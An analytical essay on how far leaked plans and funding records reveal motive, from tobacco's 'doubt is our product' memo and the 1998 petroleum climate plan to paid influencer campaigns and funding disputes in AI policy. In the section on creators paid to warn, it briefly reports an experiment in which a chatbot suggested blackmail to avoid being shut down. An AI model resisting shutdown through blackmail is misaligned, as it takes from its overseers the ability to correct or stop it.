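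"Doubt is our product" comes from an unsigned nine-page paper of 1969 in the files of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company. The fullest account of its origin is SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in a wiki that tracks corporate lobbying. An anti-smoking foundation helped pay for the wiki's tobacco pages. Its editors call it an educated guess that Robert Pittman, a senior brand marketing supervisor, wrote the paper with help from three colleagues. They base the guess on a memo with an adjacent Bates number, in which John Burgard, the executive in charge of sales and public relations, ordered the project. Trinity College's *Fake News*, a teaching page, lists the author as unknown. Burgard's order matters more than the author's name because it means a senior executive asked for the proposal.

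The author suggested putting text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements to "counter the anti-cigarette forces". The author saw doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind that linked smoking with disease, and as the way to establish a controversy. Trinity College's quotation ends there, but the author went on to say that the controversy would give the company an opportunity to "put across the real facts about smoking and health".

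That sentence is hard to reconcile with reading the memo as a confession. A neighbouring paper lists the project's objectives, and the first is to rid millions of people of "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer". Another describes the campaign against cigarettes as the greatest libel of any product in the history of free enterprise. Marketers who privately accepted that smoking caused cancer would be unlikely to write to one another like this. They may have been flattering Burgard or trying out lines for the advertisements. Taken at face value, though, the papers suggest that the marketers thought the charge against cigarettes was false and wanted the public to doubt it. They would then have been sincere, although they had a commercial interest in the matter. Their opinion is also a poor guide to what the company's scientists knew.

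The company acted on the proposal. According to SourceWatch, it developed advertisements for its KOOL brand with text about smoking and disease beside or below the picture, and tested them on focus groups. Two reports on the tests survive, each about a hundred pages long. This is good evidence that managers took the idea seriously and spent money on it. Showing that the public ever saw the advertisements would require other evidence, such as a page from a magazine or a bill for the advertising space.

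A 1972 memo is better evidence of what the industry as a whole had been doing. Fred Panzer, who worked for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, wrote to its president that the industry had relied on a single strategy for nearly twenty years (SourceWatch reproduces the passage). Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute* quotes part of that strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer was describing past practice to someone who already knew about it, so he could not easily have invented it. But he was proposing a new campaign, which gave him a reason to make the old strategy sound outdated.

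Someone might avoid denying the charge because they knew it was true or because their lawyers had advised against denying it. An industry commentary from the 1960s, reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), describes attorneys as the final censors of what the industry did about health and notes that the industry had held back many of its public relations advisers' ideas. Anyone who finds one of those ideas in the archive without the lawyers' reply could easily mistake it for policy. A federal judge later found that the tobacco companies had committed racketeering, but that finding rested on far more evidence than a few marketing papers.

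### The 1998 petroleum plan

In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty requiring industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The following April, John Cushman reported in the *New York Times* that opponents had drafted a plan to convince Americans that the treaty rested on shaky science. A congressman had the story and most of the plan printed in the Congressional Record, under the title *Industrial Group Plans to Battle Climate Treaty* (1998).

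The group had met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Joe Walker, who worked in public relations there, wrote up the results as the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) and credited twelve other contributors. Three came from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity firm Southern Company, and most of the others came from think tanks and campaign groups. Walker sent the draft to the team for comment, but hoped that a "plan champion" would then take it to possible funders. The draft was therefore partly a sales document, and its writers had a reason to make both the problem and the opportunity look large.

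The team defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and journalists would "understand" that climate science was uncertain, media coverage would treat challenges to the mainstream view as valid, and supporters of the treaty would seem out of touch with reality. To achieve this, it proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, brief science writers in the twenty largest media markets, and supply materials to schools. It budgeted $600,000 for media work, excluding advertising, and $300,000 for outreach to officials and teachers. A new climate data centre, staffed at first by people on loan from interested companies and associations, would cost another $5 million over at least two years.

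Walker's team proposed to measure progress by figures such as the share of news articles that questioned climate science and the number of radio appearances by skeptical scientists. None of the measures would have shown whether the public's understanding had become more accurate. In Seth Baum's terms, this is a plan for politicized skepticism, and the team put its political purpose in writing.

The version in the Congressional Record replaces part of the outreach section with a row of asterisks. Walker's full text has a proposal there for information kits that would "arm these influentials to raise serious questions on the science issue". The cut made the plan look slightly milder, although the congressman who submitted this version was attacking the plan.

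The most informative passage about motive explains why the team wanted to argue about science. According to the passage, industry had been fighting the treaty on cost and had "ceded the science". The team considered the economic objections valid but thought they let others portray the United States as selfish, while a scientific objection would put the country in "a stronger moral position". The team also had a poll of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% of whom said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted whether human activity was causing long-term climate change.

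So the team chose the message at least partly because they expected it to work. If the poll had favoured arguments about petrol prices, they would presumably have talked more about those. This is good evidence of why they voiced doubts about the science, but much weaker evidence of whether they had those doubts, since people who believe several arguments may also lead with the most persuasive one.

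On belief, the team wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing or whether humans had any influence on it. They added that most "true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty. A reader might dismiss this as salesmanship. But the plan's intended audiences included the industry's own senior leaders, whom the team wanted to convince that the science was uncertain. People who have agreed to spread a lie do not usually set out to persuade their own bosses of it. (The team's stated reason was that convinced executives would make stronger ambassadors, which would be true whether or not the message was.)

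The plan is even weaker evidence of the scientists' motives. Walker's team wanted to find researchers whose work already "supports our position" and give them publicity and support. A physicist who had doubted global warming for years could have accepted the media training and gone on the radio without changing any opinions. Walker's proposed count of radio appearances would have included both that physicist and one who said much the same on the radio without ever hearing of the plan.

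### Whether anyone carried out the plan

Walker told Cushman that the plan was "very, very tentative" and that nobody had yet asked industry executives to pay for it. Industry representatives confirmed that the documents were authentic, but stressed that the participating organisations had not formally approved them. Chevron and Southern acknowledged that their people had attended meetings. According to SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)*, the involvement of Candace Crandall, a named contributor, was later disputed.

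Two weeks after the story appeared, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group, defended the plan in its newsletter, *Climate Watch* (1998). The coalition described the document as a summary of discussions among an informal group, and the proposed programme as a way for the public to hear from climate experts. It also claimed that Phil Clapp, the environmental campaigner who gave the papers to the *Times*, had done so for the "specific purpose" of ruining the effort to raise money for the plan. Clapp had said that exposing the plan would probably have that effect. The coalition may have been right about his motive, but his prediction doesn't establish it, because people can expect a result without acting to bring it about.

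Members of the team later said that they had abandoned the plan long ago. DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Industry's Global Climate Science Communications Plan in Action* (2015) disputes this. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate denial, argues that those who were in the room carried out the plan to varying degrees. Its evidence on schools is mixed:

- ExxonMobil gave the National Science Teachers Association about $6 million for a programme between 1996 and 2006. The payments began two years before anyone drafted the plan.
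- Jeffrey Salmon, a member of the team, founded a group to supply environmental materials to teachers. He did so in 1997, also before the plan.
- The petroleum institute funded an energy course for schools with a budget of $1 million, and the organisation running it hired a manager in 1998. The timing fits. But the institute's related website mentioned climate change only once, to explain that carbon dioxide traps heat and "is believed to raise the heat of the earth's atmosphere".
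- The plan named John Stossel as a television journalist who might be persuaded to examine the science. A programme sending his material to schools began in 1999, and a segment he made in 2009 questioned the link between emissions and warming. Stossel was a committed libertarian who might have made the segment anyway.

The organisations at the meeting already opposed climate regulation and worked with schools and the press. Over seventeen years, they would probably have done many things that resembled items in the plan even if Walker had thrown it away in May 1998, so the resemblances are weak evidence of adoption. Minutes of the follow-up meeting scheduled for 17 April, or a grant agreement that cited the plan, would be much stronger evidence. SourceWatch found no group with the name proposed for the $5 million data centre, though its editors think the idea may have inspired similar groups.

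The drafters may have meant the plan seriously even if it was never adopted. Publicity may have stopped it, as Clapp expected, and a plan that fails because of a leak is as good evidence of its drafters' aims as one that succeeds. Doubt about whether the plan was adopted matters more for claims about what the companies decided as organisations, or how the campaign affected the public.

### Paid posts about Chinese AI

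The AI industry's recent campaigns have produced more mundane documents. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections and must disclose its donors.) In spring 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, to join a campaign it was running for Build American AI. She wrote about the offer in WIRED in May. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the campaign, includes long excerpts.

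Lorenz reported offers such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. The campaign's message was that China's progress in AI threatened Americans and that the United States had to stay ahead. In sample wording from Build American AI, the speaker worried that China might take jobs and get "personal data from me and my kids". The campaign had started with women who posted about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences. According to a briefing document, it planned to add political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who posted about lifestyle.

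The brief is unusually good evidence of what the organisation wanted said, and to whom. Other creators confirmed to Lorenz that they had received similar offers, so the pitch was not just one employee's idea. Because the agency was sending the pitch out, nobody had to pick a damaging line from a large archive. The campaign had also moved beyond planning. Lorenz found two parenting and family influencers who had posted videos about the importance of American AI, which they labelled as advertisements without disclosing the advertiser.

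The brief is poor evidence of what anyone believed. The staff of Build American AI may be alarmed about China, and the influencers may agree with them or may not have thought about it much. One sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard", which invites the speaker to present a client's message as a personal discovery, though some creators may in fact have learned it from the brief. The fee does explain why someone who normally posts about children's sports would mention the AI race that week.

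The message also differs from AI risk skepticism. The quoted parts of the brief contain no request that creators call AI safe or describe catastrophe as unlikely. The script is a warning about AI, with China as the source of the danger. Someone who fears that superhuman AI could kill everyone might want Americans to build it first for that reason.

### An invented reporter and two accounts

Around the same time, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, was looking into an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen had asked Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, to comment on a story about a bill in Tennessee. The story already had a headline, and Chen would only take answers in writing. Johnston (2026) concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most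 advanced AI development, had also received an email from Chen, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" (PauseAI, *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*).

Chen's supposed employer was a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston ran all 94 of its articles through a program that detects AI-written text, which classified only three as human work. The site's code was stronger evidence, because it contained a button for generating a draft story and a box for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer". The articles on AI criticised Anthropic and states that wanted to regulate AI, and blamed activists and journalists for violence against OpenAI.

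Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site was much weaker. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm, had promoted the site's articles and was quoted in one. Novus listed as a client Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston hedged the last step with "If I'm right", and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links "not a smoking gun". Johnston also had a grievance, since he believed the same political network had set up an anonymous account to attack him.

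Leading the Future then replied, in a statement quoted by Obsolete, that it had not known about the site, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The denial does little to settle the matter, because an organisation would deny knowledge whether or not it had any. But Leading the Future had no obvious reason to volunteer that one of its vendors had used the site unless this was true. The reply therefore strengthened Johnston's case for a connection but left open who had ordered what.

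Some of Johnston's findings fit the vendor explanation quite well. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry and several Republican candidates for the Senate, so the site looks more like a tool a firm uses for many clients than one designed for a single super PAC. But someone decided that it should pursue critics of the AI industry. The vendor's instructions and invoices would help show whether that person worked for Leading the Future, and whether "without our knowledge" means only that nobody there asked what the vendor was doing.

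Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people worried about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. The second account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle, and predicted an AI apocalypse in less than twelve months. Garrison Lovely describes the accounts in Obsolete but does not give the evidence connecting them to the group.

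If the connection is real, this is the clearest sign of insincerity in the episode, because whoever paid for an account mocking fears of AI is unlikely to have believed that the world would end within a year. But the insincere statements would be the warnings, and the person running "Doomers are dumb" may have meant every word. Impersonating opponents to discredit them is deceptive whatever the impersonator thinks about AI, and people who are certain they are right may find such deception easier to excuse.

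### Creators paid to warn

Groups worried about AI also pay people to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced content creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content, and its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos on popular YouTube channels. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for its own videos in 2025 and 2026.

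These arrangements show the same things as the Build American AI brief. ControlAI wants a mass audience to worry about superhuman AI and pays creators to reach that audience. An accuser could call the resulting videos bought opinion, with about as much justification as in the Build American AI case. The fee shows that the sponsor wanted to spread the message, but it doesn't show that the sponsor or the creator disbelieves it.

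Hank Green, a science communicator with a large following, made a paid post with ControlAI for his science channel. He told the newspaper that he takes a range of views on AI seriously, but leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Anyone who inferred Green's opinion from his sponsor's would have been wrong. Green may still have been sincere, because a presenter can think an argument deserves a hearing without accepting its conclusion.

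Campaigners who warn about AI choose their words for effect too. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he took from a detail in Anthropic's research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Like Walker's poll, the change shows how a communicator picked a message, but it isn't evidence that Spartz doubts the danger.

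The campaigns differ in whom they recruit. According to the Inquirer, safety groups tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI. Many of those creators would probably have covered the subject anyway, though perhaps less often or less alarmingly. Build American AI began with lifestyle and family creators, chosen for their audiences, who were less likely to have raised the subject on their own. Payment is therefore a better explanation for its creators' posts than for those of the creators the safety groups recruited.

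### Opposing a rule without denying a risk

When Build American AI launched, its organisers said it would press for federal regulation of AI in place of differing state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. A person can want that and still think AI might be catastrophic, because fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. Someone can also reject talk of extinction and want strict rules, as Gary Marcus does. A record of payment to oppose a bill is evidence of the payer's view of the bill, but showing the payer's view of the danger takes further evidence.

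The same gap appears in another investigation by Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* asks whether someone was paying conservative commentators to attack the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns exports of advanced chips. It compares their posts with earlier campaigns in which a marketing company had paid influencers. Even an invoice would show only that someone paid for opposition to an export rule. A chip company could want to sell more chips abroad whatever its executives believed about AI risk.

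Opposition to a rule becomes denial of a risk when the campaigner argues that the danger is imaginary. The heads of Leading the Future came closer to this when they told Axios that they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups", though they did not specify which claims they meant. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* describes how Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, uses his own social media account to cast influential critics of AI in a bad light. These statements are public, so the hostility is visible without a leak. A leaked plan would add evidence of motive if it set out to make the public doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe and explained what that doubt was supposed to achieve.

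The petroleum plan shows what such a paper might look like. It says that industry had been opposing the Kyoto treaty because of its cost, and it proposes to start attacking the science as well. The published parts of the Build American AI brief contain no such proposal. Their arguments about jobs, privacy and competition with China are closer to the economic case that Walker's team thought was not enough.

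Even such a plan would be weak evidence about skeptics outside the organisation, unless they knew of it and it affected what they said. Yann LeCun was playing down the danger of AI years before Build American AI existed, so its strategy cannot have prompted him to start.

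## Funding records

A payment is easier to verify than a state of mind. Companies keep invoices, journals print acknowledgements, and US election law requires super PACs to name their donors. A funding record can establish quite firmly who paid whom, when and how much. Accusers usually also want it to establish that the recipients say what they say because of the money.

### How well funding predicts conclusions

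Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking harms health. Two trained assessors graded each article's quality without knowing who wrote it or what hypotheses Barnes and Bero were testing. Barnes and Bero classed authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Affiliated authors wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that judged passive smoking harmless.

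*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, published in the BMJ, reports that 29 of 31 reviews by affiliated authors (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 by unaffiliated authors (13%). Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The BMJ article says 88 times, but it mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found an odds ratio of 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by affiliated authors reached a different conclusion, but even an odds ratio of 16 is a very large effect. No other factor they tested predicted a review's conclusion.

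A "harmless" verdict from an affiliated author was therefore almost no evidence about smoke, whatever the author's motives were.

The effect is much smaller in drug research. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review covers 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60 of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

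Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets the drug), so sloppy methods did not explain the difference. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers inferred that industry studies have a bias that the usual checks miss. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to fund trials of drugs they expect to work.

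### Three explanations for one correlation

Neither study can establish why funding and conclusions are correlated. The money may have changed what the recipients thought, or at least what they wrote. It may have gone to people who already held the view that suited the funder. Or funder and recipient may share an outlook that explains both the payment and the opinion. For example, a venture capitalist and a computer scientist might both have decided in the 1990s that fears about new technology are usually overblown. The investor might now pay for the scientist's lectures on AI without either having influenced the other, and might have done so even without owning any AI shares.

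These explanations predict different things about individuals. If money changes views, a recipient's opinion should shift after the first payment. If funders pick people for their views, the opinion should predate the payment, and the payments should stop if the opinion changes. If funder and recipient share an outlook, they should also agree on subjects where the funder has nothing to gain. Barnes and Bero's classification could not separate these cases, because a scientist who had doubted the dangers of passive smoking for years before speaking at an industry symposium counted as affiliated, and so did one who changed sides after receiving a grant.

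### How funders can mislead without corrupting anyone

Selection by funders means backing people who already hold a convenient view, without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a medical disaster. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and tested them by whether they steadied the heartbeat. These trials took days or weeks and cost far less than trials that took years to count deaths.

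Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also organised a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with generous funding published more, so they wrote the textbooks and sat on the government's advisory panels. Measuring heartbeats became the normal method even among researchers whom no company paid. In 1989 a large trial finally counted deaths and found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

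Holman and Bruner say that Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with industry. Winkle took company money but still found signs of deadly side effects, and he started testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies then cancelled his contracts.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to show that selection could do this on its own, without funding affecting anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment succeeds 50% of the time, but each researcher's methods make the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds those whose methods inflate the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. The funding only pays for extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the methods of someone already in the field. Researchers who run more trials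 are more likely to be copied. If all twenty run 75 trials a round, each has a 5% chance of being copied by the next newcomer. If the company pays for one of them to run another 100 trials, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%.

In the simulation, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger sums reduced the likelihood further. Funding from a neutral public body could add to the problem, because rewarding productive researchers would include rewarding those whom the company had made productive. When all researchers used the same methods, the company could not select among them by method, and the effect disappeared. The simulation shows that selection is enough to mislead a field, but not how often selection, rather than persuasion, is responsible.

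*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who need not pay any scientists. The scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one and report all their results. Policymakers start out doubtful and hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that went against the new treatment. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, the old one 50%, and each study has ten patients. By chance, the new treatment will work in fewer than half of the patients in about 26% of studies. With twenty scientists, the propagandist has about five genuine but misleading results to pass on each round. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would be misleading in this way.

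In many of the conditions Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The policymakers applied Bayes' rule correctly to each result but did not account for somebody having chosen which results to send them. A propagandist who paid for research and published only the favourable part did best by splitting the budget into many tiny studies. Even well-meaning journalists could slow the policymakers' learning by reporting one result for each side.

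The funding records of a campaign to mislead the public about AI risk might list only researchers who believed what they published. It would be wrong to call those researchers paid liars, even though the public had been misled.

### The sugar review

In 2016 Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, of the University of California, San Francisco, used archives to show that the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, had paid for an influential 1967 review of diet and heart disease. Three Harvard nutrition researchers, McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, wrote the review. The nutritionist Marion Nestle called the 2016 findings a "smoking gun". According to *In defense of sugar*, a later paper on the industry's publicity, the review stressed how uncertain the evidence against sugar was and overstated how certain the evidence against saturated fat was. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for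 Favorable Harvard Research* quotes Glantz as saying the review helped delay a scientific consensus on sugar "for decades".

The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a “sugar conspiracy”?*, replied that such accounts took the comparison with tobacco too far and judged the scientists of the 1960s by later standards. They said there was no smoking gun, according to CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). They and Nestle disagree less than it seems, because she meant that the industry had meddled in science, which the payment supports, while they were denying that a conspiracy had changed the course of American dietary policy.

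In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) answered that the Harvard researchers had applied a double standard to the evidence on sugar, and denied ever concluding that the review changed policy. In a response printed alongside the letter, Johns and Oppenheimer quoted interviews in which members of the San Francisco group had said roughly that the review did change policy.

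The most useful part of the exchange for judging motive is about what the Harvard researchers already believed. Johns and Oppenheimer point out that the group had just finished a major study confirming its longstanding belief that saturated fat was the main dietary danger and that sugar mattered little. The dairy industry had helped pay for that study, and the result was bad for the industry. In their account, the sugar industry noticed a group that already agreed with it, and there is no evidence that the review would have come out differently without sugar money. Kearns and colleagues say that Hegsted's other work has no bearing on whether the review was biased. Both points can be right, because a double standard is a flaw in the review whatever its cause, and sincere belief in the theory about fat could have produced it as easily as payment could.

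However, *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, traces the industry's funding of Stare back to 1944, more than twenty years before the review. The first grant was for work on tooth decay, so it may not have affected his views on heart disease. But the early funding makes it harder to show that Stare formed those views before he had any reason to please the sugar industry.

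Without the foundation's money, the Harvard group might have written the same review or none at all. If they would not have written one, the payment had an effect even though it changed nobody's mind.

Kearns and colleagues later found that in the 1970s the foundation stopped funding a project, and did not disclose its preliminary results, after the work strengthened the case against sugar. This conduct resembles the selective publication in Weatherall and colleagues' model, and it is better evidence of the foundation's motives than the 1967 review is of Harvard's. Kearns told The Verge that her group was studying the effects of the industry's research programme, not the "(unobservable) motivations" of individuals.

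### Company money in AI research

In 2020, before the current AI boom, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* compared technology companies' funding of computer science with tobacco funding. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), it found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding or awards from one. Such ties are a poor explanation for why some professors doubt that AI is dangerous, because they are so common that many professors who fear AI will have them too.

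Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) measured funding more directly in a larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because some authors don't acknowledge their funders. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

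The citation counts fit one step in Holman and Bruner's account, in which funded researchers gain influence. They would also fit if companies were good at spotting strong researchers. The study offers no evidence on the step about convenient views, because it does not record what any paper concluded about risk. Most of the papers probably concluded nothing about it.

Casper and colleagues discuss calls for "evidence-based AI policy", which ask governments to wait for strong evidence before imposing demanding rules. They print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill, and the third is from a 1990 paper by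 Fred Singer against action on climate change.

The resemblance is weak evidence of motive, because people ask for more evidence whether they are stalling or sincerely unsure. In the case of the heart drugs, Lown's cautious group wanted better evidence, while a speaker at the industry's conference called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Anyone could collect similar quotations from people whose doubts turned out to be justified. Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context, though they also say that calls for more evidence often serve as a pretext for delay.

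*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added in October 2024 stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

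Readers deserved to know about these ties, since they might have read the article differently. But the ties show only that five of the authors had an interest, not that it affected what they wrote. The other twelve authors signed the same text, so people could evidently agree with it without having a company to protect. The article called for strong evidence before highly committal policies, as well as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and incident reporting. It did not deny that AI is dangerous. Evidence that the interest mattered would be something like a draft in which the five had weakened a recommendation that affected their firms.

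### Who pays for Leading the Future

Political donations are better documented in public than research grants, but the record is incomplete. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the election filings of the super PAC of that name, lists the largest donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These gifts make up $75 million of the roughly $81 million that the network's committees have reported raising. In April 2026, however, the network announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may come from pledges and from gifts to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

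The filings are good evidence that these four people want industry-friendly candidates to win, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Brockman made his donation in September 2025, and fourteen months later he joined Sam Altman in arguing for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that AI is dangerous and that the laws Leading the Future opposes are a bad remedy.

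Accounts differ on whether OpenAI itself is a funder. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans' support was personal, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. But on 3 May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted a reporter that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". In a later message, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run the super PAC. Transformer published both messages in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

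Leamer had no obvious reason to invent this. But he could easily have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, because people in AI politics often name the network after its donors' companies. Michael Cohen, for example, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to the opposing side, told Transformer that he was motivated by "the OpenAI/a16z PAC". Leamer also may not have known exactly whose money he was spending, since by his own account it came through Leading the Future. His phrase "corporate funders" is harder to explain as shorthand, and suggests that at least one insider thought of the donors as companies with influence.

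OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied, in unusually specific terms, that OpenAI was a funder. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliated nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. A single bank record could disprove that statement, which makes it somewhat more credible than a vague denial.

OpenAI could also have had influence without paying. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network, and Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he picked Vlasto. Neither organisation denied this when asked. After OpenAI endorsed an AI safety bill in Illinois, Build American AI endorsed it too, although another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. Vlasto and Moffat might have been following OpenAI, or they might have seen no point in fighting a bill that had already passed. The Tech Oversight Project treats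 Lehane's role and Brockman's money as proof that the super PAC does OpenAI's bidding. Even if it does, that would show only which policies OpenAI wanted.

### Money behind the warnings

Skeptics make the same argument in reverse. In November 2025 David Sacks wrote that American distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion to spend. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes his claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Most of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

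If the figures are right, a small group of rich people has paid for a large share of the public warnings about AI. This supports the claim that donors amplified the warnings, but they may have found researchers who were already worried. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down", but organisations that use the same language and share a funder may not be coordinating with one another.

Sacks also claimed that the money had worked, citing a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States said that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence that philanthropy caused it. Stronger evidence would be that American opinion soured as the grants arrived, especially among people the funded groups had reached. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about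 cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the donors emphasise. If so, the alleged billion dollars of propaganda has not been very effective at spreading its message.

Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was by far the largest funder on Weiss-Blatt's map. It replied that technology has greatly improved human life, but that AI also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum think so too. This answers a charge of hostility to technology but does not address whether the public hears more about catastrophe because of the grants.

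Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to three super PACs. Anthropic barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs. That money must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name. Leading the Future disclosed everyone who had given to its super PAC, but Build American AI does not name its donors either. Cohen told Transformer that giving through a nonprofit like this "seems pretty standard".

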